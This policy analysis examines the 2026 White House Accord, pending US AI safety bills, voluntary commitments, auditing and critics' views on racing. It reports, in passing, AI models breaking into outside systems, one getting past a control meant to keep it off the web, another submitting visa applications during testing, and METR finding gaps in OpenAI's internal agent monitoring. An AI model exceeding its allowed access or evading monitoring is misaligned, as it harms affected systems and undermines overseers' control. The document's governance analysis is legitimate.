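| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approve each advanced model before release | A full licensing system |
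| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |

All three would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. In September, by contrast, Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

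The SAFE AI Act resembles what companies had recently volunteered. Anthropic let in embedded evaluators in August, and within four months the bill proposed putting government evaluators in every frontier developer. The bill would also allow restrictions on the growth of capabilities, similar to Amodei's speed limit and Pachocki's common limits. It goes further than the companies did because the government would choose the evaluators and set the limits. The bill's sponsors may have reached some of these ideas independently, but Anthropic's example at least makes it harder for other companies to say that embedded evaluation is impossible.

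The Accord deserves little credit for the new bills. Democrats won November's midterm elections and will control both chambers from January, and AI companies kept disclosing incidents in which their models had broken into other systems. Either could explain why Congress became more active. But the bills do show that the Accord didn't remove the demand for law. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent distrusted the leaders of AI companies. People who don't trust a company's leaders have little reason to accept its promises in place of a law. Demand might have been higher without the Accord, but 91 percent left little room for it to rise.

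None of the three bills had become law by early December, and all will lapse when the present Congress ends in January unless their sponsors reintroduce them. A Democratic majority would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mixture of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would be working mainly under voluntary agreements and state laws until the middle of 2028.

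The Accord's members are making their promises more specific. On 3 December they and the administration agreed to deadlines for four of its goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The first is to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Two of the three bills rely on independent organisations to test models, so having auditors already at work would make those bills easier to carry out. But opponents could also argue that Congress should wait for the audit results. If members of Congress who now support a bill start making that argument, it will be better evidence that the Accord is forestalling legislation than anything that happened in September.

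### Rules that nobody has published

The Trump administration has also created a system partway between a voluntary commitment and a law. An executive order in June set up a voluntary 30-day period for the government to examine powerful new models before release, but gave it no authority to approve or block them, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). By October, Conner (2026) was calling the review a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the arrangement into law.

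This would be a short path from voluntary practice to statute if the framework for these reviews were public. The administration finalised it in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. The companies and officials who use the framework may learn a lot about what works, but legislators in Sacramento or Brussels can't copy a text they haven't seen, and a holdout can't follow it.

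### The landmine treaty

A national law can bind holdouts at home, but American developers' promises would have to influence China in some other way. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a test of whether commitments can influence countries that stay out, because more than 160 countries joined it but the United States, Russia and China never did.

The United States nevertheless moved towards the treaty's rules. It has hardly used such mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 President Obama promised to follow the treaty's main terms everywhere except the Korean Peninsula. Supporters of the treaty can reasonably claim that it made mines look unacceptable even to a country that had not signed. But the United States had stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty, so some of its restraint had other causes. The restraint was also reversible. Trump dropped Obama's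 policy in 2020, Biden restored it in 2022, and in 2024 Biden approved sending mines to Ukraine.

The norm did little to restrain Russia, a powerful country outside the treaty that saw a military advantage in using mines. Russia has laid them on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, have since left the treaty because they wanted the option of using mines to defend themselves.

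Frontier AI is a harder case than landmines. American commanders could do without mines because other weapons did much the same job, but the American and Chinese governments both regard advanced AI as central to their economic and military power. Mines also leave visible victims and can be found in the ground, so campaigners could show who was using them, whereas a developer can train a dangerous model in a data centre without outsiders knowing.

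The landmine treaty is therefore more encouraging for safeguards that require little sacrifice than for a slowdown. Chinese developers might start filtering out requests for help with biological weapons because not filtering them looks irresponsible and they would give up little by filtering. A norm against rapid progress would require them to give up something they value much more. A holdout can also change its neighbours' behaviour, as it did with the countries that left the treaty.

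## False reassurance and whether signatories keep their promises

A safety agreement creates false reassurance when it leads people to believe that risk has fallen more than it has. This does harm if they take fewer precautions as a result. If others cut their precautions too far, the agreement can leave people in more danger even though its members have become more careful.

Suppose AI agents at a bank attempt ten harmful payments a year, and the bank's staff catch half of them, so five go through. The agents' developer then signs a safety agreement. The bank expects the developer's new controls to prevent 60 percent of the attempts, which would leave four a year, so it stops checking payments to save money. But the controls prevent only 20 percent, and eight harmful payments go through. If the bank had kept checking, its staff would have caught half of those eight, and only four would have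 gone through.

The bank overrated the controls, but this did harm only because it also dropped the checks. Dropping them would have been reasonable if the controls had been as good as the bank thought.

People can overrate a safety agreement by forgetting that some developers didn't sign it, or by assuming that those who did will keep their promises. Suppose five developers each create a fifth of the risk, and three sign an agreement to halve their shares. Someone who thinks all five have signed expects the total risk to fall by 50 percent. If the three keep their promises, it falls by 30 percent. If they do only half of what they promised, it falls by 15 percent, which is 35 percentage points less than expected. Of that shortfall, 20 points come from overlooking the two developers that didn't sign and 15 from broken promises.

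Auditing signatories can reveal only whether they have broken their promises. When people are determined to misuse AI, overlooking the developers that haven't signed is usually a worse mistake than wrongly trusting those that have, because attackers can turn to the non-signatories.

### The text of the White House Accord

Mark Zuckerberg was the chief architect of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he discussed its principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch at which the executives agreed to it. Huang gathered support among the guests, and he and administration officials reportedly helped shape the text. The companies therefore largely wrote their own promises. They knew what was practical, but they also had a reason to leave out anything they might fail to do.

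The signatories start from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Their accord then sets out four layers of control and audit (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord originally had no timetable. The last column gives the December deadlines reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

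| Layer | What a frontier developer should do | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from breaking into other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
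| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the people running and checking the controls, and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January |

The fourth layer addresses a weakness in the second. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team can do little about executives who ignore it, but a board committee that hears from the team directly at least has the authority to overrule them.

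The companies have to hire auditors by the end of December but have no deadline for finishing an audit. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined the "critical areas" in which the White House wants controls on models' alignment. Each company sets its own minimum standards, so it could meet the January deadline by setting low ones. Auditors report to the company's own board, and the public may learn only that the company has hired an auditor.

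The Accord also has no penalties and no one to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", but safety advocates pointed out that this does not make it enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

When a promise is morally but not legally binding, a company that breaks it loses money only if it is found out. Suppose keeping a promise would cost a company $30 million, and it would lose $200 million in business if the public learned that it had broken the promise. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, breaking the promise costs an average of $20 million, so a company that cares only about money will break it. If the chance is 20 percent, the average is $40 million, and the company will keep the promise. Better outside checks can therefore make an unenforceable promise more reliable, even without fines.

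### What the signatories have done since

The administration has created an overseer of sorts, an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission. Its first "action" came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force can therefore respond to a member's failure, but it has no stated penalty to impose under the Accord.

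OpenAI has done the most to tie new work to the Accord, presenting its November evaluator pilots as a way to keep its promises. Anthropic met much of the third layer before the Accord existed, because METR's evaluators were already working there. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would fit the signatories' promise to meet regularly on standards.

The clearest step Meta, Nvidia and xAI have taken so far is agreeing to the December dates. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that all six companies must also draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of the year.

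This is reasonable progress for an agreement just over two months old, but most of it is plans and appointments. Deutscher notes that the leading companies' existing guardrails against cyberattacks didn't always work. The OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face got past a control meant to keep it off the web. Someone who had checked only that the control existed would have been wrongly reassured.

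### How well companies kept earlier promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments and gave credit for what each company had publicly disclosed about its behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent.

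The companies did worst on protecting unreleased model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 percent.

A company that scores zero may still protect its weights, because the rubric measures what companies disclose, and a company may keep its defences secret so as not to help thieves. A company can also get credit for describing a practice that its staff often ignore. But if a company has disclosed nothing, the public has little basis for confidence in it, whatever it does in private.

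The Seoul signatories' promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check, and at least six of the 20 still hadn't kept it by late 2025. xAI had published only a draft by the February 2025 deadline. It said it would finish the framework within three months, but took until August.

A published framework can also be weak. Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would still have scored only 52 percent. Most frameworks didn't say how much risk the company would accept or which capabilities would make it pause. The Seoul signatories had promised to set out thresholds for severe risk, so it is fair to fault them for these omissions even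 if aviation-style criteria are too strict for a young field.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers a wider range of behaviour. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators, including risk assessment, information sharing and plans for controlling very advanced AI. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five some form of D. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, which may affect what it chooses to measure. The grades predate the Hugging Face attack and the arrival of embedded evaluators.

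### Comparing signatories with holdouts

Six of the eight developers in the same index had signed the Seoul commitments, and two, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had not. In a rough comparison on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A), the signatories averaged about 1.7 and the other two about 1.0.

Almost all of that difference comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The other three signatories, xAI, Zhipu and Meta, averaged about 1.1, hardly better than the two companies that had promised nothing at Seoul. The summit probably did little to raise the leaders' scores, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks months before it. Signing is easier for companies that already take safety seriously, which makes an agreement look more effective than it is.

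Voluntary agreements can also attract companies with worse records. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that American chemical companies set up after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. They found that companies that polluted more were more likely to join, and that members improved more slowly than non-members. The programme had no real penalties at the time, so a company with a bad reputation could gain from membership without doing much.

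The White House Accord could attract companies already open to outside evaluation or companies with recent incidents. Its members include Anthropic, which had already invited evaluators in, but three members had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. A simple comparison of members' and non-members' incidents in 2027 might make the Accord look harmful only because companies with incidents had more reason to sign.

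Comparing changes over time would be more informative. Suppose researchers score the six signatories and a group of similar non-members in September 2026 and again a year later. If the signatories rise from 50 to 65 and the others from 50 to 60, a fair first estimate of the Accord's effect is 5 points, not 15. Microsoft and Amazon are the obvious comparison, since both had safety frameworks and neither signed. But two companies are a very small group, and they may copy the Accord's practices, which would hide some of its effect.

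### When outsiders check

In October 2026, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which describes how two outside researchers tested OpenAI's system for monitoring the AI agents it uses internally. They found gaps, including some activity that the system did not cover at all. OpenAI's own description could easily have left the impression that the monitoring was more complete.

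OpenAI has since widened its monitoring, but the Hugging Face attack also gave it a strong reason to do so, so METR doesn't deserve all the credit. Still, outside testing can narrow the gap between how well people think a safeguard works and how well it actually works, because the public learns to expect less of it and the company learns what to fix.

Such a correction can come late. The findings published in October described the system as it stood in July, so they were already partly out of date. Anyone who had relied on the system in the meantime would have been too confident. Companies sometimes have good reasons for a delay, such as fixing a vulnerability before attackers hear of it, but they could disclose immediately that a problem exists and give the details later.

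### Whether agreements make people less careful

There is little direct evidence that AI safety agreements have made the public or officials less vigilant. The closest evidence comes from Malhotra and colleagues, who found that voluntary environmental programmes reduced support for strict regulation.

The Accord's supporters hoped to reassure people. Zuckerberg said the basic idea was to give the public and customers "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend" (quoted in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). But most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, so they are unlikely to put too much trust in the companies' promises.

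Customers may be more easily reassured than voters. A company that buys AI agents has to decide how closely to supervise them, and it saves money if it can rely on the seller's controls. A falsely reassured company would therefore spend less on security, an effect that opinion polls can't detect.

An external audit alone does not guarantee safety. In August 2012, outside auditors certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi under SA8000, a voluntary international standard for working conditions that includes fire safety. About three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. The case is weaker evidence that certificates make buyers careless, since nobody knows whether foreign buyers would have inspected the factory themselves if it had not been certified.

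People sometimes hear more reassurance than a statement contains. At the December meeting, the task force and the six companies said that recent AI discoveries affecting cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That may well be right, but it does not rule out a narrow threat or one that arrives in a few years. A bank that remembers only "no threat" might put off replacing old encryption.

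Researchers could test for false reassurance by randomly dividing people into three groups. They would tell the first group nothing about the Accord, describe its promises to the second, and give the third the same description plus a list of the developers that didn't sign. Each group would then estimate how much the Accord had reduced the risk and say how much it would spend on its own precautions. If the second group chose to spend less than the third, false reassurance would come partly from overlooking the developers that didn't sign. The experiment would be more useful with officials and corporate security managers, because they control more of the precautions.

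### What a weak promise is good for

Critics often dismiss vague promises as worthless. The Batch's *ChatGPT Performance Drifts, Apple Grapples With Generative AI* called most points in the companies' first White House commitments, made in 2023, so vague that the companies could declare success while doing little new. After the Accord, Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only liability, regulation and a change to the race itself would reduce the risks (quoted by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

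Others reply that even a weak public promise gives people a standard to hold a company to. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* welcomed the 2023 pledges as a step towards public accountability, and hoped they would prepare the way for binding rules. Wang and colleagues could score the companies only because the companies had promised something. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, likewise considers the Accord a positive step in many ways, while noting that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. (The White House also calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.)

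A voluntary promise can become awkward for the company that made it, as Google found in 2025. It released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March but took weeks to publish details of its safety tests. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments, as *Time* reported in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. Google said it was keeping them. The accusation had no legal consequences, but the Seoul text let the parliamentarians cite a promise Google had made instead of only asking for a favour.

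Breaking a public promise can also have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy agreements between the United States and Europe. An AI company that falsely told customers it had an independent safety auditor might face a similar case. Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, though its chairman now sits on the task force.

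A promise is more useful to critics if they can prove that a company broke it. Nobody can easily prove that a company's controls are not "robust", but on 1 January 2027 any journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor. The December dates therefore improved the Accord more than their modest content suggests, at least for the promises that outsiders can check.

### What makes an agreement informative

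An agreement is less likely to mislead people if members publish their test results, not just that they ran tests. A company testing a filter against cyberattacks could publish how many dangerous requests it tried, how many got through and how often the filter blocked harmless ones. Customers could then decide how much checking they still needed to do themselves. Some details would help attackers, but the overall failure rate usually wouldn't.

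Outside evaluators also need enough access to find a problem, and the freedom to report it. Suppose people think there is an even chance a company's controls work. If an auditor with enough access passes 95 percent of working controls and 10 percent of faulty ones, a pass should raise their confidence to about 90 percent. If poor access increases the share of faulty controls that pass to 60 percent, a pass should raise their confidence only to about 61 percent. The public can't tell these two audits apart unless the auditor explains what the company let it see.

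The easiest improvement is to list the important developers that haven't joined, with a rough estimate of how much frontier training and use the agreement leaves out. Non-members are hard to keep track of because membership differs between agreements. Microsoft did not sign the Accord, but in November it signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Faisal reports that the White House task force will now deal with the Accord's signatories through the Frontier Model Forum, to which Microsoft and Amazon also belong. A casual reader could easily conclude that Microsoft and Amazon had signed the Accord. One line under each announcement, naming them and the leading Chinese developers as non-members, would prevent that mistake.

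## Whether agreements among leaders make racing look acceptable

Some critics would object to an agreement among leading AI developers even if every member kept its promises and nobody overrated the results. They make three complaints, which people often run together:

- An agreement to continue with safeguards makes it look responsible to build systems that nobody should be building.
- The leading companies get to write the rules for everyone else.
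- Talk of safety is cover for a cartel, or for regulatory capture, in which regulators end up serving the companies they are supposed to control.

A reader can accept one of these and reject the others. If the companies drafted a treaty that halted AI development worldwide, the dangerous work would stop, but the companies would still have written the rules for everyone.

### Permission to continue

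The argument that agreements legitimise racing has four premises:

1. Nobody knows how to build much more capable AI safely, so no developer can do it responsibly.
2. An agreement to carry on with safeguards persuades people that developers are acting responsibly.
3. Some of those people then stop opposing the work, or join it.
4. This makes a halt less likely, and the lost chance of a halt matters more than the safeguards.

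The Machine Intelligence Research Institute firmly holds the first premise. Scher and colleagues at the institute call preventing superintelligence until its risks are under control "the only acceptable solution". Their proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the level at which California starts to require a safety framework. By that standard, training a frontier model under the White House Accord is forbidden, however good the company's auditors are.

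In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, then seek a deal with China, and resume slowly only if China seems determined to race. He objects to Amodei's statement that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". If pacing becomes the accepted responsible position, a pause may start to look extreme.

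### Two worlds with the same pace

Suppose two worlds develop AI at the same speed and with the same safeguards, but the leading companies in only one of them have signed an agreement to proceed carefully. The danger is equal at first, so the agreement can do harm only if it changes what someone decides later.

An engineer who would have refused a job on moral grounds might accept one from a signatory. A pension fund that avoids tobacco might decide that AI developers are respectable enough to invest in. If forty extra engineers join companies that already employ ten thousand, progress will hardly speed up. But an official who decides that a treaty is no longer worth years of negotiation could do far more damage, because a government can stop every developer in its territory at once.

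The agreement could also make people more cautious. An official who had dismissed the danger as science fiction might take it seriously once the companies had signed an agreement about it, and an engineer could cite the agreement when refusing to skip a test.

If these decisions change the pace of AI development, a world with the agreement and a world without it soon stop being equally dangerous. If they don't, the remaining objection is that companies shouldn't make racing look respectable. This objection is moral and doesn't depend on the agreement raising the risk.

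Losing a chance of a halt matters more when continuing development is more dangerous. The table uses invented figures to compare two people who both think that an agreement lowers the chance of disaster by two percentage points and that a worldwide halt has a 10 percent chance without an agreement.

| Chance of disaster | Pessimist | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement and no halt | 80% | 10% |
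| Agreement but no halt | 78% | 8% |
| Worldwide halt | 5% | 3% |
| Overall, without an agreement | 72.5% | 9.3% |
| Overall, if an agreement lowers the chance of a halt to 7% | 72.9% | 7.7% |
| Overall, if an agreement ends any chance of a halt | 78% | 8% |

The moderate and the pessimist can expect the same effects from the agreement and still disagree about whether to support it. The moderate should want it even if it eliminates any chance of a halt, while the pessimist should oppose it if it lowers that chance by just three percentage points.

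### Who has treated an agreement as permission

The Trump administration has come closest to using a safety agreement to justify racing. Basu sums up the terms of the White House Accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, points out that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. That same week, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026). But on the morning of the signing he had vowed not to "stifle" AI, so the Accord probably just gave him a better defence of a policy he already favoured.

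Investors don't seem to have needed the Accord to find racing acceptable. Anthropic's leaked prospectus, which Reuters described the day before the signing, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Someone willing to buy shares after reading that is unlikely to have been waiting for a one-page accord to reassure them. The critics would have better evidence if companies began citing the Accord to investors as a reason to expect lighter regulation.

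Critics claim that some people took jobs at Anthropic partly because of its old pledge to pause. The pledge may have made the work acceptable to them, though without it some might have gone to a competitor.

Public statements about slowing down don't seem to have made staff complacent. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July appeal by employees of AI companies, now has 1,386 signatories, up from 1,171. Campaigners also stayed active after the Accord. Two weeks later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #83* the launch of Team Human, a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI.

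### "They would race anyway"

Companies can reply that they would race with or without an agreement, so an agreement doesn't legitimise anything they weren't already going to do. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has given a similar reason for taking part, saying he believes the race would happen without him.

A single developer can defend racing by truthfully saying that its rivals would carry on if it stopped. The leading developers can't truthfully use this defence as a group, at least until outsiders catch up. When they agree to continue together, they choose to race in a way that none of them did when acting alone.

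In November the blogger Scott Alexander defended staying in the race and argued against a position he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Its supporters think that companies and employees who fear AI should stop building it even if others continue. According to the summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so the world may have to rely on the more careful companies being ahead when the most dangerous systems arrive. He also argues that if careful people quit, those companies will be less able to make the systems safe.

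Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause may well fail. But he thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and he expects reasonable versions of stopping would help even if the race continued.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raises a different objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that Alexander's plan amounts to the same thing as openly racing for dominance, because in both cases a group decides that it is the good side and speeds up to stay ahead of the bad one. He wants people to act in ways that would still make the world better if everyone, including their opponents, did the same.

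In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander answers that his first choice is a pause by everyone and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. The second choice differs from an ordinary race because it includes a planned stop, but that stop might be very short. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects that Anthropic will have a lead of less than a month to use for it.

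A company also has options between racing and quitting for good. Irving (2026) suggests in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a leading company could announce a pause in its capability research and move the staff to alignment and products. If nobody followed, it would resume the research. The pause would show that the company was serious without taking it out of the race permanently.

### What a refusal tells people

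A developer that considers an agreement too weak can refuse to sign, but people may misunderstand why. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, Furchtgott-Roth and Arner suspect that the White House offered concessions to companies that signed the 2023 commitments and threatened those that might refuse. They give no direct evidence, but if they are right, a signature may show only that a company wanted to stay on good terms with the government.

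If Anthropic had refused to sign the Accord, many people would have attributed the refusal to its feud with the government rather than to the Accord's text. Amodei signed but called it only "a start". Signing with a public reservation gives the agreement less legitimacy than signing enthusiastically, and it keeps the company in later talks.

### Rules written by the leaders

The day after the leaders endorsed pacing, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, argued against letting them write the rules. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he says an antitrust waiver would let a few dominant companies set safety standards and the pace of progress together. He argues that those standards would apply to companies and countries that had no part in writing them, and that the dominant companies would favour rules that protected their own position. Gomez agrees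 that "AI needs guardrails" and says the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate".

Gomez compares the leaders' plans to the American system for rating bonds. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave official status to three rating agencies without publishing criteria for others to qualify. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three official agencies, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Gomez also cites Europe's 1985 antitrust exemption for car makers, who had argued that cars were so complex that manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them.

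New credit rating agencies couldn't easily enter the market, and existing ones depended on the companies they rated. In 2006, Congress made it easier for new agencies to qualify, but bond issuers still paid for most ratings. Similarly, giving Cohere a seat on an AI standards body wouldn't necessarily make the body's evaluators more independent.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but says all of his proposals benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require tests and audits that it already carries out. Karpf's main doubt is whether embedded evaluators will stay independent. If they sit beside Anthropic's staff and do similar work for a fifth of the pay, he says, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He argues that supervisors inside banks are effective because the government can impose severe fines. Without that threat, he expects the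 evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

METR is a partial counterexample, since it took no payment for its October assessment and has disagreed with Anthropic in public. But it can't order Anthropic to change anything. Legal powers don't guarantee effective oversight either, since American regulators had examiners working inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis.

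Karpf also complains that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, but a single costly decision is a poor guide to a company's motives. OpenAI's Sam Altman has postponed his company's listing to concentrate on safety, and Karpf trusts him less than Amodei.

A rule can be good even if it benefits whoever wrote it. One test is to compare what it costs smaller companies with the risk they create. A $5 million audit is 0.05 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 5 percent for one that takes in $100 million. That burden may be fair if the small company's model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the model only summarises documents, the rule mostly protects larger competitors.

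### Sacks's dare

David Sacks accused the companies of something worse than writing convenient rules. When he dared OpenAI and Anthropic in September to slow down without the government, he added that if they didn't, their proposals were "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop" (quoted by Berkowitz). His argument can be set out like this:

1. The companies could slow down now if they wanted to.
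2. They are asking for government help instead.
3. A joint slowdown or new regulation would protect them from competition.
4. So protection from competition is what they really want.

The first premise is literally true. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) agrees but adds that competition and the pursuit of profit are obstacles. This weakens the inference from the first three premises to the conclusion, because a company that sincerely feared being overtaken would also ask for help.

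Suppose there is an even chance that a company is sincere, and that competition is so strong that a sincere company would slow down alone only 20 percent of the time and an insincere one 5 percent. If the company slows down, the chance that it is sincere rises from 50 to 80 percent, but if it doesn't, the chance falls only to about 46 percent. Sacks's test is therefore much better at showing that a company is sincere than that it is insincere.

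Anthropic has since passed a small version of the test with its six-week training delay and its 14-day wait. Lifland's group estimates that the training delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, though it thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait as progress accelerated, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. These steps are weak evidence of sincerity because they don't slow the company much.

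Motives also don't determine whether an agreement is harmful. Sincere companies can still form a cartel that hurts customers, and a safeguard can work even if companies adopt it for selfish reasons. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, argues that antitrust authorities should ask whether a collaboration is likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude competitors or suppress innovation. A joint slowdown restricts output whatever its members' motives, so the case for allowing one depends on how dangerous the delayed models are.

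### Staying out on principle or for advantage

The people who object most strongly to building frontier AI don't run frontier companies, so they never appear among the holdouts. An agreement could therefore include every important developer while everyone who thinks the work should stop still opposes it.

Some developers have principled reasons to stay out of particular agreements. A developer that publishes its models may believe that such an important technology should belong to everyone. Buterin sympathizes with open-weight developers in China and elsewhere partly for this reason. Another may accept safeguards but refuse to let competitors choose them. Other developers stay out because safeguards cost money, or because they hope to win customers from members that refuse certain requests.

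The motives can overlap. Gomez's objection to rules written in Silicon Valley also suits Cohere, which competes with the companies that would write them. But Cohere signed the White House commitments in 2023 and the Seoul commitments in 2024, so it doesn't reject every agreement. Offering a holdout the same safeguards under fairer terms, such as a vote on the standards, could help separate the two motives. A developer that objected only to who wrote the standards should accept. If it raises a new objection each time the terms improve, it probably wants the advantage of staying out.

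This makes membership a misleading measure of an agreement. Suppose three careful developers refuse a pact because it has no independent audits, while five careless ones sign it because it requires nothing of them. Most have joined, but the holdouts may be safer than the members. A holdout that follows equally strict rules of its own does little to weaken an agreement's effect on risk, but one that stays out to sell what members refuse to sell can undo much of that effect.

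### What better terms can fix

Outsiders have repeatedly asked for a say in the rules. After the 2023 commitments, Mozilla's Griffin argued in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* that civil society groups, academics and mission-oriented companies should help shape them. When AI executives at the 2026 G7 summit proposed sharing oversight with governments, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting, provided that governments and civil society joined the process and the results were enforceable.

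| Complaint | Terms that would help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders write the rules | Published criteria, votes for smaller developers and civil society, lighter duties for less capable models | The leaders would still know the most about frontier models |
| Evaluators depend on the companies | Pay from a common fund, a waiting period before an evaluator can join a company, government power to act on findings | Evaluators and staff would still belong to the same small field |
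| The agreement is a cartel | A public authority sets any speed limit, the limit expires unless renewed, and members don't discuss prices | A slowdown would still shield the leaders from some competition |
| The agreement makes racing look acceptable | A statement that members don't claim further development is safe, and a condition under which they will stop | Members would still be building the systems |

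The terms in the last row could make an agreement less misleading, but only an agreement to stop could satisfy someone who thinks the work itself is unacceptable.

Even so, many people who want a halt support some partial steps. Scher and colleagues include a staged plan for reaching their treaty. Lifland backs embedded evaluators and calls Amodei's latest proposals a step in the right direction. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing while insisting on practical solutions. To enforce a halt, a government would need inspectors who understood AI companies and ways to check what their chips were doing. An agreement that develops this expertise and these checks can make a halt easier to carry out, even if it also makes continued AI development look more respectable.
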